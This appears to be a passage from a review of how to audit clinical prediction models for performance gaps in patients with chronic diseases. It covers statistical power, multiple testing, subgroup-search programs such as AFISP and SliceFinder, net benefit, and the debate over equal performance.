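Here n is the number of patients with the event in the smallest group, and p is a reference rate, set at 0.30. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of finding a gap of that size at the 5% significance level. Gap size had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the number of tasks in which the gap was significant. Dividing each gap by its detectable gap raised the correlation to 0.78.

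Age shows why this matters. The gap between age groups was 0.11 and was not significant in any of the 16 tasks. But with only 30 events in the smallest group, the detectable gap was 0.33, so the audit could have missed a difference three times as large as the one it observed. By the same formula, finding a 5-point gap in sensitivity takes about 1,300 patients with the event in each group. (The paper puts this at roughly 8,000 patients per group, though its own simulation gave only a 73% chance of success at that size.)

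The detectable gap is only a rough guide. The disability gap was 0.095, well below its detectable gap of 0.17, yet it was statistically significant in every task. This may be because the formula uses only the number of patients with the event, while the test can also detect gaps in false positives, which are measured in the much larger group without the event.

Very small groups also tend to produce the largest gaps. Roy and colleagues reported a gap of up to 0.54 for any single characteristic, but 0.70 when they combined race with insurance. The smallest of those 14 combined groups had an average of three patients with the event, so one patient could change its sensitivity by 33 points. The researchers didn't test these combinations for significance and don't present them as findings. An audit of all 32 combinations of five diseases would have the same problem.

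To show that a model performs about equally well in two groups, an auditor has to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin. Suppose the model has an AUROC of 0.75 both in the group with 30 events and in a comparison group with 300 events among 3,000 patients. The observed gap is zero, but its interval runs from −0.11 to 0.11, so the result is inconclusive if a gap of 0.05 matters. This comparison could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 0.16, which is larger than the 0.13 gap between the healthiest and sickest patients in the Medicare model.

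A conclusive result isn't always reliable either. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated audits of whether an update had changed the gaps between groups, using a margin of 0.5 percentage points. In one set of 2,000 audits, correct conclusions rose from 78 to 376, but wrong ones rose from 3 to 43, or from about 4% to 10% of all conclusions. They recommend stating the margin and using intervals that suit how the data were collected.

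### Sixty comparisons

Ten diseases and six measures make 60 comparisons. If the model works equally well for everyone and the auditor tests each comparison at the 5% level, three will be significant on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 95%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 60 tests needs a p-value below 0.0008. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there is no true gap. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies this correction after comparing each group with all the other patients. The correction keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it will miss many real gaps in small groups.

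The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/60, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/60, and so on. It then finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that comparison and every one before it. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.0012, 0.002 and 0.02, and the rest are larger than 0.05, it flags three, while Bonferroni flags one. As *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) explains, the procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged groups. This suits an audit meant to choose which groups to investigate further.

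Making fewer comparisons is even easier. An auditor can name in advance the few diseases and measures that matter most for the decision, and label everything else exploratory. Automated searches try far more groups, so they need further safeguards, such as the minimum group size of 50 patients that Neher and Wolfson found practical.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Instead of judging each small group by its own data, an auditor can combine the group's result with what the other groups show. One version, called empirical Bayes, takes a weighted average of the group's own estimate and the average for all groups. The weight on the group's own estimate is

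v / (v + s²)

where v is how much true performance varies between groups (as a variance) and s is the standard error of the group's estimate. A large group keeps almost its own figure, while a small one moves toward the average.

Of the 100 invented patients with cirrhosis, 22 died, but the model had predicted 11 deaths, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 2.0. The standard error of its logarithm is about 0.19. If the true ratios for different diseases average 1.0 and typically differ from it by about 20%, the weight on the cirrhosis group's own ratio is 0.53, and the combined estimate is about 1.4.

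In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024), such estimates were at least as precise as the alternatives in six of eight prediction tasks with tabular data, none of them medical. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates performance in a combined group partly from other groups that share some of its characteristics, and reports reliable results for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Applied to diseases, this method would estimate the error in patients with both COPD and cirrhosis partly from patients with only one of them. *SureMap* (2024) also combines results from different organizations that use the same model. That could suit a product like the Epic Sepsis Model, since hundreds of hospitals together have many cirrhosis patients even if a single hospital may have few.

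These methods work best when the groups resemble each other, so they may suit some diseases badly. If a model fails badly in cirrhosis and nowhere else, borrowing from the other diseases will make the failure look smaller, and the ratio of 1.4 will be further from the truth than the raw 2.0. An auditor who uses these methods should publish the raw estimate and the number of events next to the combined estimate.

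## Searching the data for groups in which a model fails

Every audit described so far starts with a list of groups chosen in advance. A list of single diseases can miss a failure that affects only patients with a particular combination. Suppose a model underestimates risk by 10 percentage points in people who have both anemia and lung disease, and is right on average for everyone else. If 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients with anemia also have lung disease, the average error across the anemia group is only 1 point, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance. With 80 diseases, an auditor would have 3,160 pairs and 82,160 sets of three to check.

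Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognized subsets of patients in which the model may do badly. In one of their examples, a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain and only 0.77 for those without. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. A radiologist noticed the pattern while reading the model's errors. Reviewing tens of thousands of hospital records this way would take far too long, so researchers have written programs to do the searching.

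### How AFISP works

*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presents AFISP, a program developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. Running the program requires a finished risk model and a set of patients with known outcomes.

1. The auditor chooses the features that may define a group, such as diagnoses, age or type of admission. The risk model doesn't have to use them.
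2. A second model learns from these features how large the risk model's error usually is for each kind of patient.
3. The program ranks patients by this expected error. It then takes the largest fraction of the worst-ranked patients in which the AUROC is below a limit set by the auditor.
4. A third model, SIRUS, learns to tell this worst fraction from everyone else. It builds many decision trees and keeps the short rules that recur in them, such as "has anemia and lung disease".
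5. The program calculates the AUROC among all patients who fit each rule, and keeps the rules for which it is significantly below the limit.

The quantity in step 2 is

μ(w) = E[ℓ(Y, ŝ) | W = w]

where Y is the outcome, ŝ the predicted risk, ℓ the loss (a measure of error) and W the chosen features. Ranking patients by their actual errors would mostly collect surprises, such as a healthy person who died despite a correctly predicted risk of 1%. The program estimates each patient's expected loss from other patients' data, a method that comes from Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. Their version can also hold some features constant, so that the worst fraction has, for example, the same ages as the whole sample. AFISP leaves this option out, though it would help to separate the effect of a disease from that of age.

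### Thirteen groups at Johns Hopkins

The team tried AFISP on a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital, move to intensive care unexpectedly or stay there for a long time. They built the model to imitate the Advanced Alert Monitor, a system that reduced deaths when 19 hospitals used it. The real system makes a new prediction every hour, while the imitation makes only one, from the first data of each stay, so the imitation's failures are not evidence about the real system.

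The team trained the model at one hospital and evaluated it on 60,998 admissions to that hospital and four others in the same network. The 91 features included more than 80 diagnoses. The AUROC was 0.986 for all patients and 0.919 for the worst 5%. The team set the limit at 0.944, the AUROC of a baseline model they had also trained, and the AUROC for the worst 10% was below that limit. AFISP derived 13 groups from that 10%, and the table shows eight of them.

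| Group | Patients | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |
| Sepsis and anemia | 606 | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Acute respiratory failure, no bronchitis | 1,095 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
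| Nonspecific lung disease, no infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) |
| Transfer from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |

Nine of the 13 groups combine features, so an audit of one feature at a time would not have found them. Some combinations matter a lot, such as sepsis with anemia, where the AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.91 in patients with sepsis. Others add almost nothing. For example, limiting acute respiratory failure to patients without bronchitis excludes almost no one. Two of the 13 groups have the same description, nonspecific lung disease with low blood oxygen, but one has 310 patients and the other 1,468, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong.

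The evidence for some groups is weaker than the paper's p-values suggest. These are below 0.0001 for all 13 groups, but the interval for lung disease without infection includes the limit of 0.944. The program calculates p-values from 100 random resamples of the patients and probably counts each resample as new evidence. If so, it shares this weakness with Hoche and colleagues' tool.

A low AUROC in these groups may also reflect case mix rather than a fault in the model. The limit of 0.944 comes from all patients, including many healthy ones who are easy to rank below the sick. The search is also more likely to select patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. With log loss, a common choice, a correct prediction of 2% has an expected loss of 0.10, compared with 0.67 for a correct prediction of 40%, so the search would find a "worst" fraction of patients even if every predicted risk were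 correct. Comparing each group's AUROC with the value expected from its predicted risks, as Sadatsafavi and colleagues do, would show how much of the gap case mix can explain.

The team then tested whether more training data would help the worst group. They kept the rest of the training data fixed, added patients with anemia and nonspecific lung disease, and retrained the model. Adding 2,000 such patients raised the group's AUROC to about that of many other groups, and also raised the AUROC for all patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that more data would largely close the gap. But the added patients came from four hospitals absent from the original training data, so the model may have learned about those hospitals as well as about these conditions. Adding 2,000 patients without these conditions from the same hospitals would have separated the two effects.

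### Diagnoses that may have come too late

Several of the groups depend on acute diagnoses such as sepsis and respiratory failure. The model makes its prediction at the start of the stay, and it is unclear from the paper's main text whether the diagnoses were already on record by then. If they were recorded later, the respiratory failure group would include patients who looked well on arrival, got a low score and deteriorated days later. These patients would lower the group's AUROC, even though their first readings may have shown no sign that they would deteriorate.

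This is a serious possibility for respiratory failure in particular. Ramadan and colleagues used discharge codes to predict death, and acute respiratory failure was the second most important code in one model and the fourth in another. They consider it safe to use chronic conditions carried over from earlier visits. By that standard, transfer from a nursing facility is a sound way to define a group, and so is anemia if it was recorded before admission. "Nonspecific lung disease" is harder to judge, because the label doesn't show whether the disease is chronic, and it falls under the same heading in the diagnosis codes as acute respiratory failure.

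Groups based on later diagnoses, such as sepsis that develops during the stay, may help a developer understand what goes wrong. Doctors can't use them as a warning on admission, because they don't yet know which patients will receive those diagnoses.

### Checking every combination

A more thorough approach is to test all the combinations up to a certain size. SliceFinder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe, compares the model's average loss in each "slice" of the data, such as men with dementia, with its average loss in everyone else. A slice has to pass a significance test and also have a large enough effect size:

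φ = √2 × (L_S − L_R) / √(σ_S² + σ_R²)

L_S and L_R are the average losses in the slice and in the rest of the data, and σ² is the variance of the individual losses. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. SliceFinder starts with slices defined by a single feature, gives priority to large slices, and limits false discoveries during the search.

Subbaswamy and colleagues ran SliceFinder on the same patients, with at most two features per slice and a minimum effect size of 0.4. It flagged 748 of the 34,716 possible slices, and many of the flagged slices overlapped heavily. They report that the 748 included all 13 of AFISP's groups. This seems inconsistent with the minimum slice size of 400 patients, since two of the 13 groups had only 306 and 310.

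Thirteen groups are much easier for an expert to review than 748, but the search that returns fewer groups can miss a faulty one. In a simulation of patients with ten features and one planted faulty group, SliceFinder found the group in 49 of 50 runs and AFISP in 43. (These counts are implied by the reported 94.6% and 83.4%, which are the midpoints of the confidence intervals.) The test was easy because the faulty group contained a quarter of all patients and their outcomes were as random as coin tosses, whereas AFISP's worst group at Johns Hopkins made up less than 1% of admissions. AFISP's main advantage is speed, since SliceFinder slows down sharply as the number of features grows.

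### The unfairness tree

AFISP and SliceFinder look for large errors of any kind. The unfairness tree, which Neher and Wolfson published in August 2026, can look specifically for miscalibration. For each feature, the program sorts the patients by their value, then compares the share of all actual events with the share of all predicted events up to each point:

T = max over z of | Σ Yᵢ·1[Zᵢ ≤ z] / Σ Yᵢ − Σ ŝᵢ·1[Zᵢ ≤ z] / Σ ŝᵢ |

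Here 1[Zᵢ ≤ z] is 1 if the patient's value is z or lower and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospital patients, the 100 with cirrhosis accounted for 22 of the 94 deaths (23%) but only 11 of the 83 predicted deaths (13%), so T for cirrhosis is 0.10. Where treatment may have changed outcomes, the program replaces Y with the estimated outcome without treatment.

To see whether chance could explain a T of that size, the program shuffles the data. It keeps each patient's outcome and prediction together, gives the pair to a random patient, and recalculates T. It does this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a T at least as large as the real one. If the smallest p-value passes a Bonferroni correction, the program splits the patients on that feature, at the value where T is largest. It then repeats the procedure within each part, up to five levels deep. The end points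 of the tree are the groups. (A search through AFISP's 91 features would need far more shuffles, because the corrected threshold would be about 1 in 1,800.)

Because the test divides by the totals, it cannot detect that a model underestimates everyone's risk by the same proportion. In that case T is zero on average, so the auditor must check the overall observed-to-expected ratio separately.

The tree also tests one feature at a time. If errors cancel out among all cancer patients, as they could in the pneumonia data, and also within each age group, neither feature shows a gap and the tree may never make its first split. AFISP is less vulnerable because it uses losses, which are never negative and so can't cancel.

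For each setting, Neher and Wolfson tested the tree on 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients. When the model was right for everyone, the tree made a split in 4.8% of runs, close to the intended 5%. They then made the model overestimate risk in people with either of two characteristics, and by more in people with both.

| Size of the error | Made any split | Found a responsible feature | Found the combination |
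|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Moderate | 35.8% | 24.6% | 2.4% |
| Large | 94.0% | 92.4% | 29.2% |

In the "large" setting, the model predicted a risk of 29% for a patient with both characteristics whose true risk was 20%. The tree nearly always detected a problem of that size but identified the combination in fewer than a third of runs. Larger datasets gave better results, but the simulation's settings imply that about 40% of patients would have had the event without treatment. A hospital where 5% of patients die would need about 8,000 patients to have as many events.

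The researchers also applied the tree to six models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from the GUSTO-I trial. They fitted the models on 20% of the patients, searched for groups in 60% and kept 20% for checking. The models had similar AUROCs, from 0.78 to 0.82, but the trees showed sizable errors in some groups. Age, sex, systolic blood pressure and Killip class (a bedside grade of heart failure after a heart attack) came up repeatedly in the trees.

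One of the more detailed models underestimated risk in 5,013 patients outside the US who had no previous cardiovascular disease and whose chest pain took more than an hour to ease. It overestimated risk in 5,993 US patients who had no severe heart failure and whose heart attacks were in particular parts of the heart. When the researchers searched for differences in sensitivity or positive predictive value instead, the trees selected partly different features. Few of the 17 features they searched were chronic diseases, so the trial is better evidence about how the method behaves than about which comorbidities make models fail.

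### Confirming a group in new patients

If a search picks out a group because the model performed poorly in it, the model will usually perform better in new patients from that group. Suppose an auditor examines 200 groups, the true AUROC is 0.80 in all of them, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. The lowest of the 200 estimates will be around 0.72, but in new patients that group's AUROC will be about 0.80. If the model really does worse in some groups, the lowest estimate is probably due partly to a real difference and partly to chance, so the gap will shrink in new patients but not disappear.

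Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) show in *SubROC* that an unrestrained search can go badly wrong. Their program searches one part of the data for groups, defined by combinations of features, in which the model has a low AUROC. It then tests those groups in another part of the data against random sets of the same size and event rate. They tried it on public datasets about subjects such as income and credit. In the five datasets with results in the main text, a plain search for the lowest AUROC picked groups averaging only 22 to 29 members, and just one of the 25 top groups passed the test.

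Siegl and colleagues then made the search favor larger groups with more even numbers of events and non-events. In the largest dataset, 99 of the top 100 groups now passed, but in two others only 22 and 38 did. In the smallest, with 690 people, the search found 41 groups and none passed.

The same caution applies to searches for groups in which a model does well, because chance can make its performance in those groups look better than it is. *Quantitative assessment of neonatal health using dried blood spot metabolite profiles* uses an AUROC-based search to find newborns for whom its risk score works best.

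AFISP found its groups and measured their AUROCs in the same patients, so some groups may look worse than they are by chance. This hardly affects the conclusion for the worst group, because its AUROC of 0.81 is about nine standard errors below the limit, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than five standard errors even in 34,716 attempts. It could matter a good deal for the groups with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.93.

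Neher and Wolfson held back some patients from the search, and they describe the errors measured during the search as exploratory. The groups' errors in the two sets of patients were strongly correlated, especially after the researchers excluded very small groups. But the correlation would be just as strong if every error were half as large in the held-back patients, so an audit should report the size of each error in both sets.

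To confirm that a model fails in a group, an auditor should set some patients aside before the search, ideally from another hospital or a later period. After the search, the auditor writes down the exact definition of each promising group, then measures its gap in the set-aside patients, with a confidence interval. Only the groups tested in this second step need a correction for multiple tests. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.01 for five groups, compared with about 0.0000014 for all 34,716 slices.

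The drawback is that rare groups then contain even fewer patients. A fifth of the Johns Hopkins admissions would include only about 110 patients with anemia and nonspecific lung disease, so hospitals may have to pool their data to confirm that a model fails in such a group.

### Searches compared with clinicians' lists

None of these studies compared the results of a search with a list of groups that clinicians said they would worry about. The closest evidence comes from medical images. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* examines a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 groups that a clustering program found, and from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded information such as age, sex and other findings. The paper concludes that the search exposes larger gaps.

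One group accounts for most of that difference. The program used the model's predictions to form the groups, and this one consists almost entirely of images that the model had flagged. Sensitivity in such a group is necessarily close to 100% and specificity close to zero (here they were 98% and 2%). The model's accuracy in this group, 0.61, is roughly the share of flagged images that really showed an enlarged heart. Without this group, the accuracy range is 0.76 to 0.92, hardly wider than for the recorded groups. The search also left some differences unexplained. Sensitivity was 39% in one group and 15% in another, though the only known distinguishing feature of both was support devices such as tubes.

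In Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study, a radiologist's labels revealed a weakness that a simple clustering program missed. The model sorted limb X-rays into normal and abnormal with an AUROC of 0.91 overall, but only 0.76 for worn joints. Worn joints made up 12% of the program's high-error cluster and 8% of its low-error cluster, so a reviewer comparing the clusters would probably not have noticed them. The程序 program worked much better on X-rays of collapsed lungs, where chest drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster. A search can therefore usefully add to a clinician's list of groups to check, but it is a poor replacement for that list.

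*A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* uses both approaches on a model that detects heart attacks. The paper reports performance in a hand-picked list of groups. It also tests whether each three-character diagnosis code was unusually common or rare among the patients for whom the model had confidently predicted the wrong class. This covers nearly all comorbidities and gives each result a clear name, but testing codes one at a time can still miss combinations. For hospitals that lack such records, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents CAPRA, a method for finding hidden groups in medical images without information about the patients.

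If a list of groups chosen in advance is very long, some groups will have too few patients, as also happens in a search. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* checks 158 such groups for disagreement between two models, using about 50,000 intensive care admissions. In nine groups, the difference between the models' AUROCs was clearly larger than a preset minimum, but only one of them, the cardiac patients, was large enough for a reliable result.

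## How a gap harms patients and what can be done about it

A performance gap harms patients only when a wrong prediction changes what somebody does. Suppose an alert misses 50 of every 100 hospital patients with cirrhosis who are about to deteriorate, and 30 of every 100 other patients who are about to deteriorate (invented numbers). Nurses notice 70% of the missed cases anyway, which leaves 15 patients with cirrhosis and 9 others unnoticed. If earlier treatment would have saved one in five of these, the missed alerts lead to three deaths among the patients with cirrhosis and about two among the others. A gap of 20 percentage points in sensitivity therefore leads to a difference of about one death per 100 deteriorating patients. That difference depends as much on how often nurses notice missed cases and how well earlier treatment works as it does on the model.

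### What goes wrong at the bedside

When a model underestimates risk, a patient may go home too early or go without a drug that would have helped. A low score can also make staff less watchful than they would have been without a model. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes this as a theoretical risk with sepsis alerts. Some models may estimate a low risk just because a patient has had few tests, and a reassured doctor may then delay the tests that would have revealed the infection.

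Overestimating risk leads to treatment that has side effects and little benefit. It also produces false alerts, which staff learn to ignore. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* cites an estimate that links 15% of avoidable hospital deaths to failures to recognize or act on deterioration. It also attributes alert fatigue to traditional early warning scores, but does not report how many of the deaths followed an ignored alert.

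A high predicted risk can also lead doctors to withhold care because they think it is futile. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of small cell lung cancer, where prognostic scores are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment. Overestimating a patient's risk can therefore lead to either overtreatment or undertreatment, depending on the clinic.

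### Why chronic illness adds to the damage

A patient with severe COPD has little spare lung capacity, so a delay in treating pneumonia can be fatal even when a healthier person would survive it. If a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, missing it also does more harm to patients whose risk is higher. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) estimated from American insurance records that 25% of people with chronic kidney disease had a heart attack, a stroke or fatal heart disease within ten years, compared with 11% of people without it. They also estimated that a moderate dose of a statin lowers this risk by 27.5%. Failing to treat therefore adds about 7 percentage points of risk for a typical patient with kidney disease and 3 for a typical person without it. Kidney disease may change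 how well statins work, so the true difference could be smaller.

Sicker patients also get more scores, as the NEWS data showed, and each one is another chance of a false alert.

Chronic disease is more common among old, disabled or poor people, who may find it harder to question a decision or get a second opinion. It can also be more common in some ethnic groups. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* that type 2 diabetes is three to five times as common in Britain's minority ethnic communities. A model that performs poorly in people with diabetes will therefore harm those communities disproportionately.

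### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

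Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumor (invented numbers). When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow tumors and 50 with fast tumors survive for six months. Without it, 70 patients with slow tumors still survive, but only 30 with fast tumors do. Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients survive for six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

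A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 50% survival for fast tumors and only 30% of those patients survived. But hospitals often respond to poor calibration by updating the model with recent data. The updated model would accurately predict 30% survival, and that prediction would seem to justify withholding the treatment.

Conversely, if a useful alert leads doctors to save many of the patients with the highest scores, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUROC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might switch the alert off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that a model that changes treatment stays calibrated only if the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose care changed.

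Models tend to predict the worst outcomes for patients with serious chronic diseases, so these patients are especially vulnerable to self-fulfilling predictions. If doctors refuse intensive care to people with COPD because a score overestimates their risk, more of these patients will die, and their deaths will make the score look accurate. The best test of a model's effect on patients is a trial that gives the model to some clinicians, chosen at random, and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have it. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model provides weaker evidence, because staffing, treatments and patients may change at the same time.

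### What direct evidence of harm exists

There appears to be no direct evidence that a performance gap by chronic disease has caused deaths or complications. The audits of NEWS, QRISK3 and the other scores calculated predictions from past records, so they show which errors a model would make but not how those errors affected patients. The best evidence of harm from a model in use is still Obermeyer and colleagues' study, in which Black patients lost places in a care program. That study compared groups by race and measured access to the program, not what happened to the patients who missed it.

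CHARTwatch, which predicts death or transfer to intensive care on hospital wards, has been tested unusually thoroughly in practice. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Verma and colleagues of 13,649 general medicine admissions, before and after the alerts began, alongside 8,470 admissions to specialist units without alerts. Deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% in general medicine. The change was not statistically significant within any group defined by age, sex, homelessness or neighborhood, and these groups don't show how patients with particular chronic diseases fared.

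Among homeless patients, new orders about whether to attempt resuscitation rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. These may reflect overdue conversations, but they also suggest that an alert can quickly lead to decisions about limiting care, which would be dangerous in any group whose risk the model overestimates.

### Net benefit in two groups

Without direct evidence, researchers estimate the effect of a model's errors by giving each kind of error a weight. The usual formula is

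net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, N the number of patients and t the threshold. A doctor who uses a risk threshold of 10% for treatment accepts nine needless treatments for each patient who would have had the event. Each false positive therefore counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

The table uses the earlier example of an alert with 70% sensitivity and 75% specificity in two groups of 1,000 patients, with event rates of 30% and 10%, and a threshold of 10%. Its last three rows use an adjusted measure explained below.

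| | With the disease | Without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 210 | 70 |
| False positives | 175 | 225 |
| Net benefit of using the model | 0.191 | 0.045 |
| Net benefit of treating everyone | 0.222 | 0 |
| Adjusted: treating no one | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| Adjusted: using the model | 0.795 | 0.923 |
| Adjusted: treating everyone | 0.811 | 0.900 |

The model's net benefit is four times as large in patients with the disease as in patients without it, but patients with the disease would do even better if doctors ignored the model and treated all of them. In patients without the disease, using the model is better than treating everyone or no one. An audit that compared only error rates would show no gap between the two groups.

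Ordinary net benefit is useful for choosing between policies within a group, but misleading for comparing groups. For example, treating no one has a net benefit of zero in both groups, although it leaves 300 patients with the disease to have the event and only 100 of the others. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore propose

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

where π is the group's event rate and λ is the proportion of events that treatment prevents, set at 0.5 in the table. A group in which nobody has the event and nobody gets needless treatment scores 1.

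The best policy in the example is to treat everyone with the disease and use the model for the rest, which gives 0.811 for patients with the disease and 0.923 for those without it, a gap of 0.112. Treating everyone in both groups would narrow the gap to 0.089, but only by making patients without the disease worse off, with no benefit to patients who have it.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found the same effect when they used records from 477,558 UK Biobank volunteers to study referrals to a diabetes prevention program. A model that included ethnicity increased the benefit in every ethnic group. It also narrowed the gap in benefit between the white and Asian groups by the equivalent of 48 people staying free of diabetes per 10,000. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25 per 10,000, but it left both groups worse off.

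### The dispute over equal performance

Researchers disagree about whether it is unfair in itself for a model to perform worse in sicker patients. In *Clinical Utility Gains from Incorporating Comorbidity and Geographic Location Information*, Xu, Foryciarz and colleagues (2022) found that heart risk models ranked people with kidney disease or arthritis by risk less accurately than they ranked other people. They wrote that reducing health inequalities requires addressing such disparities.

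There are good reasons to agree. The patients who most need good decisions get the worst predictions. A disease may seem unpredictable only because developers have measured it badly, as when a model lacks a COPD patient's usual oxygen level. If developers are allowed to attribute every gap to case mix, they have little reason to look for better inputs. At least some gaps can shrink, since adding patients to the training data raised the AUROC in the anemia and lung disease group that AFISP found.

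When screening places are scarce, making the benefits more equal can also reduce the overall benefit only slightly. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues modeled lung cancer screening for at most 3% of the population, with a lower threshold for people in the most deprived areas. Compared with the policy that gave the greatest overall benefit, the policy most favorable to the most deprived fifth raised that group's benefit by 4.2 per 10,000 people and lowered the overall benefit by 0.8 per 10,000. If that group contained exactly a fifth of the people, the benefit to everyone else fell by about 2 per 10,000.

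The opposing view is that some emergencies really are harder to predict, so requiring equal performance can mean making a model worse where it works well. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this leveling down.

Suppose an alert catches 70% of emergencies in patients with a disease and 85% in everyone else. Raising the threshold for everyone else until the alert catches 70% of their emergencies would close the gap, but it would miss 15 more of every 100 emergencies in patients without the disease and would not help those who have it.

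Pfohl, Xu and colleagues trained models of heart risk with a penalty for unequal error rates between groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex. As the penalty grew, the error rates converged, but the AUROC fell in every racial and ethnic group. Under a strong penalty, the predictions bunched around the average risk, so the models overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Net benefit also fell in every group. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the lost benefit but made the error rates unequal again.

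*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* reports similar problems in models that predict which patients will stop opioid addiction treatment too early. Changing the thresholds narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and White patients, but usually by raising the rate for White patients. In some cases the rate rose for both groups. Reweighting the training data widened the gap between age groups in two of the four models, from 5.3 to 7.5 percentage points in one and from 4.4 to 7.4 in the other.

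A compromise is to require a minimum standard for every group. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) describes a version that limits the rate of a harm, such as the share of patients wrongly denied follow-up care. Developers can meet the standard by improving the model for the worst-served group, without making it worse for anyone else. But if the program has a fixed number of places, giving more places to one group still takes them from another.

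The evidence favors judging a model by its benefit within each group over requiring equal error rates. But Pfohl, Xu and colleagues assume that the records measure outcomes equally well in every group and that there is enough capacity to treat everyone above the best threshold. The first assumption is often wrong for patients with chronic disease, since heart failure can go unrecorded in a patient with COPD. Care programs also often lack the capacity to treat everyone above the threshold. A gap is therefore still a good reason to look for a fixable cause.

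### Adding the disease as a predictor

The obvious remedy for a model that omits a disease affecting risk is to add that disease. Xu and colleagues tried this with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which include diabetes but not chronic kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis, an inflammatory joint disease that also raises heart risk. They refitted a version of the equations to the insurance records of about 2.5 million Americans, then added both diseases and the patient's location. They tested the models on another 1.06 million people. About 3% had kidney disease and 2% had rheumatoid arthritis.

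The table compares the baseline with two of the three revised models, an ordinary regression and a machine learning model made of many small decision trees. The models predict five-year risk, and the 10% threshold corresponds to a ten-year threshold of 20%.

| Group and measure | Baseline | Revised regression | Revised tree model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kidney disease** | | | |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
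| Concordance index | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Calibration test, p-value | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.40 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.1044 | 0.1045 | 0.1071 |
| **Rheumatoid arthritis** | | | |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Concordance index | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Calibration test, p-value | <0.0001 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.0620 | 0.0659 | 0.0643 |

The baseline model greatly underestimated risk in people with arthritis, and both revised models corrected the total predicted risk. They ranked patients by risk about as well as the baseline did. The low p-values show that both revised models still made errors at particular levels of risk in people with arthritis, and that the regression also did so in people with kidney disease.

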